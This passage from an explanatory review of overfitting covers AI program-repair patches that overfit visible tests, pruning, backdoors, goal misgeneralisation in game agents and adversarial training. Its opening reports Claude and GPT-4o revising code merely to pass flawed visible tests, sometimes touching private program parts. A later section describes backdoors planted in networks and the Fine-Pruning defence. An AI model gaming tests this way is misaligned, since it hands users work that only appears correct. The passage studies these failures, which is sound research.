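The oracle problem probably contributed. With Claude, e-Otter++ writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the correct code for only 63% of tasks, so many of the visible tests were wrong or missed the problem. Yet in 18 of the 22 successful revisions, Claude changed only the code. In one task involving quotation marks in the astronomy package Astropy, the revised code called a text-replacement function three times just to satisfy the visible test. Other patches accessed parts of the program meant to be private, which Ahmed and Shinnar consider a security risk.

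They tried to reduce overfitting by hiding the visible test from the model during revision, and then by also hiding the extra information about the failure. They still told the model whether its patch had passed.

| Shown during revision | Claude: passed visible test | Of these, failed held-out tests | GPT-4o: passed visible test | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 22 | 15 (68%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
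| Extra information only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding information reduced the number of overfitted patches, mostly because fewer patches passed the visible test. It didn't reliably lower the overfitting rate, and the groups are too small to show whether Claude's drop to 57% was more than chance.

Better visible tests made a larger difference. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and Shinnar replaced the generated test with the benchmark's own tests for the reported problem and held out only the tests for existing features. The overfitting rate was 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a patch that failed to solve the reported problem no longer counted as overfitted. With Claude, the better tests led to only 14 more solved tasks. Developers seldom have such tests before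 someone fixes the bug.

Most of the overfitted patches had passed the generated test before any revision. Ahmed and Shinnar had no method for detecting these patches, but they noticed that the visible test ran fewer of the changed lines in overfitted patches than in correct ones, an average of 90% versus 95%.

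## Neural networks with weights removed

Engineers can also prune a trained neural network by setting some of its weights to zero, which cuts those connections, and then training the remaining weights to compensate. Pruned networks sometimes do better on new inputs than the originals. Researchers long believed that this was because a smaller network has less room to overfit, but later experiments suggest that this explanation holds mainly when many of the training labels are wrong.

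### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two units, and each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Unit B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.02 |

To remove half the weights, we delete −0.02, −0.05 and 0.1. If all three inputs are 1, unit A's output changes from 1.25 to 1.30 and unit B's from 0.78 to 0.70. Retraining can correct these changes, for example by lowering 0.4 to 0.35 and raising 0.7 to 0.78.

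A small weight can matter a lot if its input is large. If input 2 is usually about 20, deleting the −0.05 changes unit A's output by 1, while deleting the 0.4 changes it by only 0.4. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) therefore ranks each weight w by an estimate of how much its removal would increase the training error:

saliency = h × w² / 2

Here h measures how sharply the error curves as the weight changes. If the error is half the squared difference between a unit's output and its target, h is the square of the input. The saliency is then 0.5 for the weight of −0.05 and 0.08 for the weight of 0.4, so the weight of 0.4 should be removed first.

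Le Cun and colleagues hoped that smaller networks would be faster and generalise better. They tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, many of them from postal codes. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of its 2,578 adjustable parameters with almost no change in error on the training or test data. They also removed a whole layer from an earlier, larger network. Its squared error rose tenfold on the training data but only 50% on the test data, and it misread fewer test digits than before.

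The saliency formula treats each weight separately, although deleting one weight can change how much another matters. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for these interactions and reported that the simpler methods often removed the wrong weights. In later work, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues wrote that of two networks with the same training error, the one with fewer weights typically generalises better. Domingos later rejected this form of Occam's razor.

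### Smaller size or extra training?

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, studied a modern method that prunes in rounds:

1. Train the network fully.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Return the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to its value early in training, and train again.
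4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Ten rounds of pruning leave about 11% of the weights, and 21 rounds leave 0.9%. But each round also adds almost a full course of training. An image network that normally trains for 160 passes through the data has had 1,660 passes after ten rounds. If it then beats the original, the extra training could be the reason rather than the smaller size.

To separate the two, Jin and colleagues trained networks on the same extended schedule without removing any weights. They also trained narrower networks, with fewer units in each layer, for the usual time. These were the error rates on test images.

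| Network and images | Standard training | Pruned | Extra training, all weights kept | Narrower network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |

Pruning lowered the error in all four cases, but extra training with every weight still in place did about as well or better, with one exception. The narrower networks improved only on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, pruning and extra training both reached 23.4% error, and the narrower network reached 23.9%. The version of pruning that beat extra training alone also resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and it reached 1.5% error on handwritten digits.

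The differences are small and each figure is an average of only three runs, so a difference of a tenth of a point is weak evidence. But the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from smaller size. It fits better with double descent, in which networks already large enough to fit all their data often improve when they get larger.

At the level of pruning that worked best, the pruned networks also fitted their training images better than the original networks did. The improvement was greatest on the images that most influenced what the network learned. On these ordinary data sets, pruning lowered the test error by improving training rather than by preventing overfitting.

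### When the labels are wrong

Network size did matter once Jin and colleagues gave some of the training images random wrong labels. These are the test error rates for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong training labels | Standard training | Pruned | Extra training, all weights kept | Narrower network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
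| 60% | 62.7% | 25.3% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

Extra training barely helped, while the narrower network achieved most of the improvement that pruning did. VGG-16 is an extreme case, but with 60% wrong labels, pruning lowered ResNet-32's error on CIFAR-100 only from 61.0% to 55.8%. The paper's figures for the pruned VGG-16 with the same share of wrong labels differ slightly from place to place, and the highest is 27.9%.

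When 15% of the training labels were wrong, the full-size VGG-16 memorised nearly all of the wrong ones. Its training losses correspond to a probability of 94% for a typical wrong label and 97% for a typical right one. After pruning, these figures fell to 4% and 73%. A random label follows no pattern, so the network has to store it separately, and the pruned network no longer had room. It kept most of what it had learned from the correctly labelled images because they have a lot in common. The reasoning behind the Occam bound is similar.

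If pruning helps by ignoring wrong labels, a full-size network should do just as well when trained without the mislabeled examples. Jin and colleagues tested this by discarding the training images that the pruned network got wrong and training a full-size network on the rest. When 60% of the original labels were wrong, the full-size network's error was 17.8%, well below the pruned network's. An engineer with unreliable labels might therefore do better to use a pruned network to filter the training data than to deploy the pruned network itself.

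### The shock of losing weights

The choice of which weights to remove matters surprisingly little if the network is then retrained. Le Cun and colleagues found that random deletion without retraining gave results too poor to fit on their graph. But when Jin and colleagues removed random weights in each round and retrained, the error on ordinary data was within about half a percentage point of the error with magnitude pruning. On data with wrong labels, random removal did better than magnitude pruning for three of the five networks.

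Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, went further and removed the largest weights. They studied the sudden drop in accuracy after pruning, before the network recovers. They define instability as the share of test accuracy lost in that drop, so a fall from 80% to 60% is an instability of 25%. Using CIFAR-10 images, they removed whole filters (groups of weights that respond to one pattern), choosing the smallest, the largest or random ones, and ran each setting ten times.

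Pruning that caused a larger immediate drop in accuracy tended to produce networks with higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability (how much accuracy a network kept immediately after pruning) and final accuracy was −0.73 for one network and −0.43 for another. Removing the largest filters caused the worst drops, but the networks recovered within a few passes through the data and often ended up more accurate than those that had lost their smallest filters. In the main experiments, every network classified all its training images correctly, so higher test accuracy also meant a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

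Bartoldson and colleagues then made the removal temporary by setting the filters to zero for 50 training steps and letting them learn again from zero. Final accuracy was almost the same as with permanent removal, although the finished network had as many weights as the original. Adding random noise to the weights also helped if it went on for long enough.

Their explanation is that pruning acts as noise. While some filters are missing, the others must learn to work without them, and the network ends up in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the error. Flatness also makes PAC-Bayes bounds tighter.

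Greater instability stopped helping past a certain point. When the team removed 59% of one network's weights instead of 46%, removing the largest filters no longer beat removing the smallest. Most of the experiments also left out common protections against overfitting, partly to make any benefit from pruning easier to see. Noise from pruning can't be the whole explanation, because the unpruned networks in Jin and colleagues' experiment improved just as much. The two studies disagree about what causes the improvement on ordinary data, but neither finds that a network has to end up smaller to improve.

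### Losses hidden by average accuracy

A pruned network can keep its average accuracy but get much worse at particular kinds of input. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones on each of the 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

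| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level, chance alone would make about 50 classes count as affected, so the figure for 30% pruning is little evidence of a real effect. Chance can't explain the figures for heavier pruning. Some of the affected classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

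Quantising the weights from 32 bits to 8 did less of this kind of damage. It cuts a network to a quarter of its size and affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method. Removing 70% of the weights saves a similar amount of space but affected 372 classes.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, the answers differed on about 10% of the test images. These images were already difficult for the unpruned networks, which got only 40% of them right. The researchers asked 85 people to examine a sample of affected and unaffected images without telling them which was which.

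| What people found | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or impossible to confirm | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Fine distinction needed, such as between two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |

Some of what a network loses through pruning is therefore not worth keeping, which agrees with the results on wrong labels. But the ability to tell two kinds of crab apart is useful, and losing it barely changes the average score over 1,000 classes.

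Pruned networks also did worse on altered images. With 90% of their weights removed, the networks lost about 5% of their accuracy on ordinary test images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with added shot noise, a kind of speckle. A team that used only the standard test set would miss these larger losses. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a large network's apparently spare capacity is useful for unusual inputs.

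### Removing planted behaviour

Sometimes engineers want a network to lose abilities that ordinary inputs don't use. A company that trains a network for a customer could plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one published example, a face recognition network identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person. The customer's held-out tests don't contain the trigger, so they don't detect the backdoor.

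*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a defence that relies on the units responsible for a backdoor often being inactive on clean inputs. The customer runs clean inputs through the network and records the activity of each unit in one of the later layers. She then removes units one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a set level. Finally, she fine-tunes the network by training it a little more on clean data. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked. For traffic signs, this share is adjusted for the network's ordinary mistakes.

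| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning alone can fail because gradient training hardly changes units that the training inputs never activate. Pruning removes those units, and fine-tuning then restores any accuracy lost on clean inputs.

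The pruning step fails if the planted behaviour depends on the same units as normal behaviour, since removing them would ruin the network for ordinary use. Fine-tuning may still work because clean inputs activate those units. When Liu and colleagues tested this case, the combined defence reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits and to 37% for traffic signs. They do not guarantee that the two steps will remove every backdoor, and they tested only convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

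The defence also assumes that the customer's clean data cover everything the network should be able to do. A unit that never responds to the clean examples might handle a rare but legitimate input, just as untested code in a program might.

### Pruned language models

Developers prune language models mainly to make them cheaper to run, and often check the result with multiple-choice benchmarks. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, show how much these benchmarks can miss. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, in a single pass and tested it on questions in nine languages. When the model had to write its own answers, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

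Averaged over the languages, the pruned model lost 21% of its original accuracy on written answers but only 5% on multiple choice. Of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could answer 39% only when it saw the options. The figure for English was 12%.

The pruned model may still have had the information. For questions it could answer only when given answer options, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth in the model's predictions instead of first. On one set of questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the right one appeared among them 56.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Putting one example question and answer in the prompt reduced the drop in Swahili from 23.5 points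 to 5.5.

Some of the drop may come from strict marking. On a question about the discovery of the Azores, the original model gave "Around 1427" and the pruned one gave "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century.

A model that has stopped working can also get a respectable-looking score on multiple-choice tests. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports average scores of 34.0% and 35.5% on six benchmarks for two pruned versions of the larger Qwen3-14B, compared with 72.3% for the original. Guessing would score about 33%, because two of the benchmarks offer two options per question and the rest usually offer four. With 90% and 99% of the model removed, the method with the best benchmark average left a model with infinite perplexity, meaning it could no longer predict text.

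Less drastic pruning can do much better. *ReplaceMe* (2025) presents a method for removing whole blocks of layers and reports results on harder benchmarks than usual, including competition mathematics and PhD-level questions. A pruned Llama 2 model kept its performance on nearly all of them, and a pruned Llama 3 model got slightly worse at mathematics. The method's developers ran these tests themselves. Although harder, the benchmarks don't test rarer kinds of input, so they might not reveal a loss like the one in Swahili.

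## Game-playing agents trained on randomly generated levels

A program can easily generate new levels of a video game, so games allow a direct comparison between keeping a network simple and giving it more varied tests. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) made this comparison using CoinRun, a game they designed. Training on more levels nearly eliminated the gap between agents' performance on training levels and on new ones. But the coin was in the same place in every level, and later experiments showed that agents had learned to go to that place whether or not the coin was there.

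### CoinRun and the number of levels

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A single number, the seed, determines the whole level, and there are about 4 billion seeds.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for the same number of steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the share of levels solved by two kinds of network, averaged over five runs.

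| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

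With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. An agent can memorise what to do in 100 levels, but memorising thousands is much harder. By 4,000 levels, the deeper network's gap had fallen to 2 points.

The three-layer network still had a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels, larger than the deeper network's. The opposite would be expected if simpler networks were better protected against overfitting. A version of the deeper network with more layers and twice as many channels per layer did even better.

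The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and new levels varies a lot between games. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still did 12 points worse on new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

### Penalties compared with extra levels

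Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting without adding levels. They trained the deeper network on 500 levels with each of these methods:

- An L2 penalty adds a cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, using averages over the current batch of training data.
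- Data augmentation covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
- Random actions sometimes replace the move the agent chose.

The researchers gave exact scores for the different numbers of levels but only ranked or described the other methods, so part of this table is in words.

| Change to training on 500 levels | Result on new levels |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| L2 penalty | Noticeably smaller gap |
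| Dropout | Smaller gap, but less effect than the L2 penalty |
| Batch normalisation | Significant improvement |
| Data augmentation | Improvement |
| L2 penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation together | Slightly better than any one of the three |
| Random actions | More improvement than any single method above |
| 1,000 levels | 84.8% |
| 2,000 levels | 90.9% |
| 4,000 levels | 95.9% |

Of these methods, only the L2 penalty plainly favours simplicity. It helped, but less than random actions, which work more like varied tests. A memorised series of moves soon goes wrong if some of the moves are replaced, so the agent has to handle positions its own moves wouldn't have led to. The comparison is slightly uneven because the runs with random actions and with dropout lasted twice as long as the others.

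Cobbe and colleagues found that combining three methods added little, and suggested that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting. A team that can generate more levels has little reason to rely on penalties, which matter more when new tests are hard to produce.

### Procgen's sixteen games

One simple game is weak evidence about games in general. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, including CoinRun. In almost every game, agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and closing the gap between training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks again did better on new levels, up to the largest, which had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest of the same design.

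In many games, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels. This is odd because a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the mix of easy and hard levels, since skills learned on easy levels can help with hard ones.

They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, starting again from the first level after each failure. This is close to how researchers had long tested agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

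Procgen became a standard test. The organisers of a 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), added four held-out games to the original 16. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows the usual procedure for the easier setting, training on 200 levels of a game and testing on unlimited other levels.

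Testing an agent on held-out levels from the same generator can't reveal a flawed strategy that succeeds on every level the generator makes. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warned that training on generated levels can prevent overfitting to particular levels but leave agents overfitted to the generator.

### The coin that never moved

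In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found such a mistake in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than the game needs to close the ordinary gap, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

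The score alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. An agent that chose randomly among three moves, right and the two rightward diagonals, collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may just be because the trained agent is better at staying alive.

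Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. When they did this in 2% of levels, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more. The penalty for ignoring the coin was tiny. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels and an agent that ignores it still collects it in 55% of those levels, the agent's average training score falls by only 0.9 percentage points (2% × 45%).

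The coin doesn't have to move far in training, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in another game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese near the top right corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

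Moving an object also doesn't help if the misleading pattern is something other than its position, because randomisation removes only the patterns it varies. In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When it was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The line's position had varied in training, but its colour and shape had always gone together, so the agent couldn't tell from training which of the two mattered.

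It can be hard to tell what goal an agent has learned. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin might be heading right or for the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

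A simplicity penalty is unlikely to help here, because "go right" is the simpler rule. But a simple model can make the mistake easier to spot. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent as a readable decision tree. The goal was always in the same corner, and the tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for it. When the goal was moved, the agent got stuck, which confirmed this.

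### A robot hand trained in simulation

Robot designers face a similar problem, because no simulation matches a real robot exactly. They use domain randomisation, which varies the simulation's properties, such as friction, weight and lighting, so that the robot's controller can't depend on any exact value. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI automated the choice of range for each property. As an invented example, suppose the measured friction is 1.0 and the range starts with that single value. The system sometimes sets friction to the top of its range, draws the other properties at random, and records how well the controller does. If the controller's average score over many trials is above a set threshold, the system raises the top of the range to 1.1. If the average is below a lower threshold, the system reduces the top again. It adjusts the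 bottom of the range and the limits for every other property in the same way. The controller therefore starts with an easy task and faces a wider variety of simulations as it improves.

The researchers first tested this on turning a block to a series of target positions. Each trial ended when the hand had succeeded 50 times, dropped the block, or taken too long. Each controller had ten trials on the real hand.

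| Ranges used in training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two controllers did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. The longest run isn't directly comparable because it also used more computing power. Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images. It raised the average error in the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

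On the Rubik's cube, the best controller completed half of a difficult scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, so the researchers count a completed scramble as a solve. These results relied on sensors inside the cube that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%.

The hand could also keep turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, although training had included neither. The researchers didn't measure how much worse it did. They think it coped because the controller has a memory and learned to work out the physics of whatever hand it was using. In simulation, it took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the whole cube over the first time than later in the same trial. Wide randomisation may therefore prepare a system for some changes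 outside the training ranges, if it can adapt while it runs.

### Levels that a second agent can solve

Randomly generated levels are seldom complicated. For example, walls placed at random rarely form a proper maze. A generator can search for hard levels instead, but if it is rewarded whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the goal. This leads to the same disengagement as in the contests between sorting networks and tests.

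Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by adding a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, rewards both the generator and the second agent for

regret = second agent's score − main agent's score

The main agent tries to make this difference small. In practice, both agents try each level several times, and the method takes the difference between the second agent's best score and the main agent's average. Here are some invented scores for a game that gives more points for reaching the goal quickly.

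| Level | Second agent | Main agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal behind a short wall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal at the end of a long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator gets no reward for an impossible level because the second agent fails too. It gets the highest reward for the easiest level that the main agent can't yet solve. Once the main agent learns to get round the short wall, the regret on that level disappears and the generator has to build a harder one.

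Dennis and colleagues trained agents this way in a world of small square rooms and obstacles, then tested them on layouts designed by people. On a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose generator was rewarded for their failures and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. On another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Even the PAIRED agents failed most of the time, and each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

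The formula depends on the second agent being good enough. If neither agent can solve a solvable level, the measured regret is zero and the generator isn't rewarded for producing it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible if all the players reach an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the generator and second agent can't do better by changing theirs together. Training several agents at once doesn't always lead to such an equilibrium.

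### Regret and misgeneralised goals

Regret could also help with the moved coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They define regret as the best score any agent could get on a level minus the actual agent's score, so an agent that runs past a coin it could have collected has high regret.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a maze has its cheese in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. An agent that always runs to that corner has an average score within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops at this margin may produce such an agent, which will do badly if the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment. A generator that maximises regret would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where this agent's regret could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an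 agent can see the whole level and comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of levels in the game.

The proof assumes a generator that always finds the levels with the highest regret. Practical methods find them less reliably. One method stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with training on plain random levels in three maze games, varying the share of levels that could distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

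Agents trained on random levels needed about 10% of those levels to be telling ones in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough in other games. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, every regret method succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on a level, which the researchers could work out because their mazes were small. When they couldn't, they used the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level. This worked badly in a game where agents collect keys and earn rewards by opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The levels that could expose the flaw in this strategy had 10 keys and 3 chests, and agents rarely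 achieved a high score there by luck. The estimate of the best score was therefore too low, which made the regret look small, and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

Selecting levels by regret, even when regret is computed exactly, can't help if the generator never moves the cheese. When no levels that exposed the shortcut existed at the start, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The designers don't need to know which shortcut the agent will take, but the generator must be able to vary whatever that shortcut depends on. The reward must also be correct on the rare levels that expose the shortcut, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

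*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of generators that maximise regret. They may keep choosing levels where some regret is unavoidable, such as one where the agent has to choose between two doors and can't see which hides the goal. The agent then stops improving on other levels where it could still learn. The paper's refined method continues training on those other levels.

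Estimating regret is still the main practical difficulty. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current estimates don't reliably identify the hardest levels. It also proposes building each level while the agent explores it, which gives the generator more frequent feedback.

Some researchers choose levels using a simpler measure than regret, called learnability. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p × (1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same curve as Cartlidge's moderate reward for sorting tests with λ = 0.5. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, citing a 2024 study by Rutherford and colleagues in which common regret estimates were poor guides to it.

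Learnability doesn't require an estimate of the best possible score, but it is zero for any level the agent always fails, even if the level is solvable. An agent that never finds the moved cheese would therefore get no extra practice on levels where the cheese has moved. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether learnability prevents misgeneralised goals.

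## Image classifiers trained on worst-case inputs

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose colours differ by too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. In adversarial training, an attacking program makes new adversarial examples throughout training, and the network learns to label them correctly. The tests therefore get harder as the network improves, as they did for Hillis's sorting networks, but the attacking program calculates how to change each pixel instead of using random mutation. Networks trained this way resist small changes far better than ordinary ones, but they can overfit both the training images and the attack.

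### Finding the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over weights: average over images of [maximum over allowed changes of loss(image + change, label)]

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the loss on an image, and training adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

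A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can try every allowed change. Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst one with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random allowed change and uses the gradient to find whether increasing or decreasing each value would raise the loss. It moves each value by 2 in that direction, then brings any value more than 8 from the original back to that limit. Here is one step on three invented values.

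| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 142 to 158 | 192 to 208 |
| Before the step | 103 | 143 | 207 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.004 | −0.020 | 0.001 |
| After moving by 2 | 105 | 141 | 209 |
| After pulling back | 105 | 142 | 208 |

The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so value 3 moves as far as value 2 despite its much smaller gradient. In training, the attack took seven steps on each image, and the network then learned from the altered image with the original label. The original label serves as the oracle, on the assumption that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows.

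With ordinary training, the network in these experiments got 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images right. With adversarial training, it got 87.3% right, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack on each image. The method worked better on handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network still got 89.3% right under the strongest attack the researchers tried. The best CIFAR-10 networks now reach about 75% against a harder set of attacks. These worst-case figures don't estimate the average error rate in use.

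Keeping a network small hinders this kind of training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The boundary between two classes has to keep every allowed variation of each image on the correct side, so it may need a more complicated shape than one that only separates the original images.

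### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Extra training improved accuracy on ordinary images in the pruning experiments, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can greatly reduce worst-case accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 100 passes and again after 150. Worst-case accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The loss on attacked training images fell throughout.

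The table compares the network at its peak with the network at the end of training. SVHN is a set of house numbers from street photographs.

| Images | Worst-case accuracy, peak | Worst-case accuracy, end | Ordinary accuracy, peak | Ordinary accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
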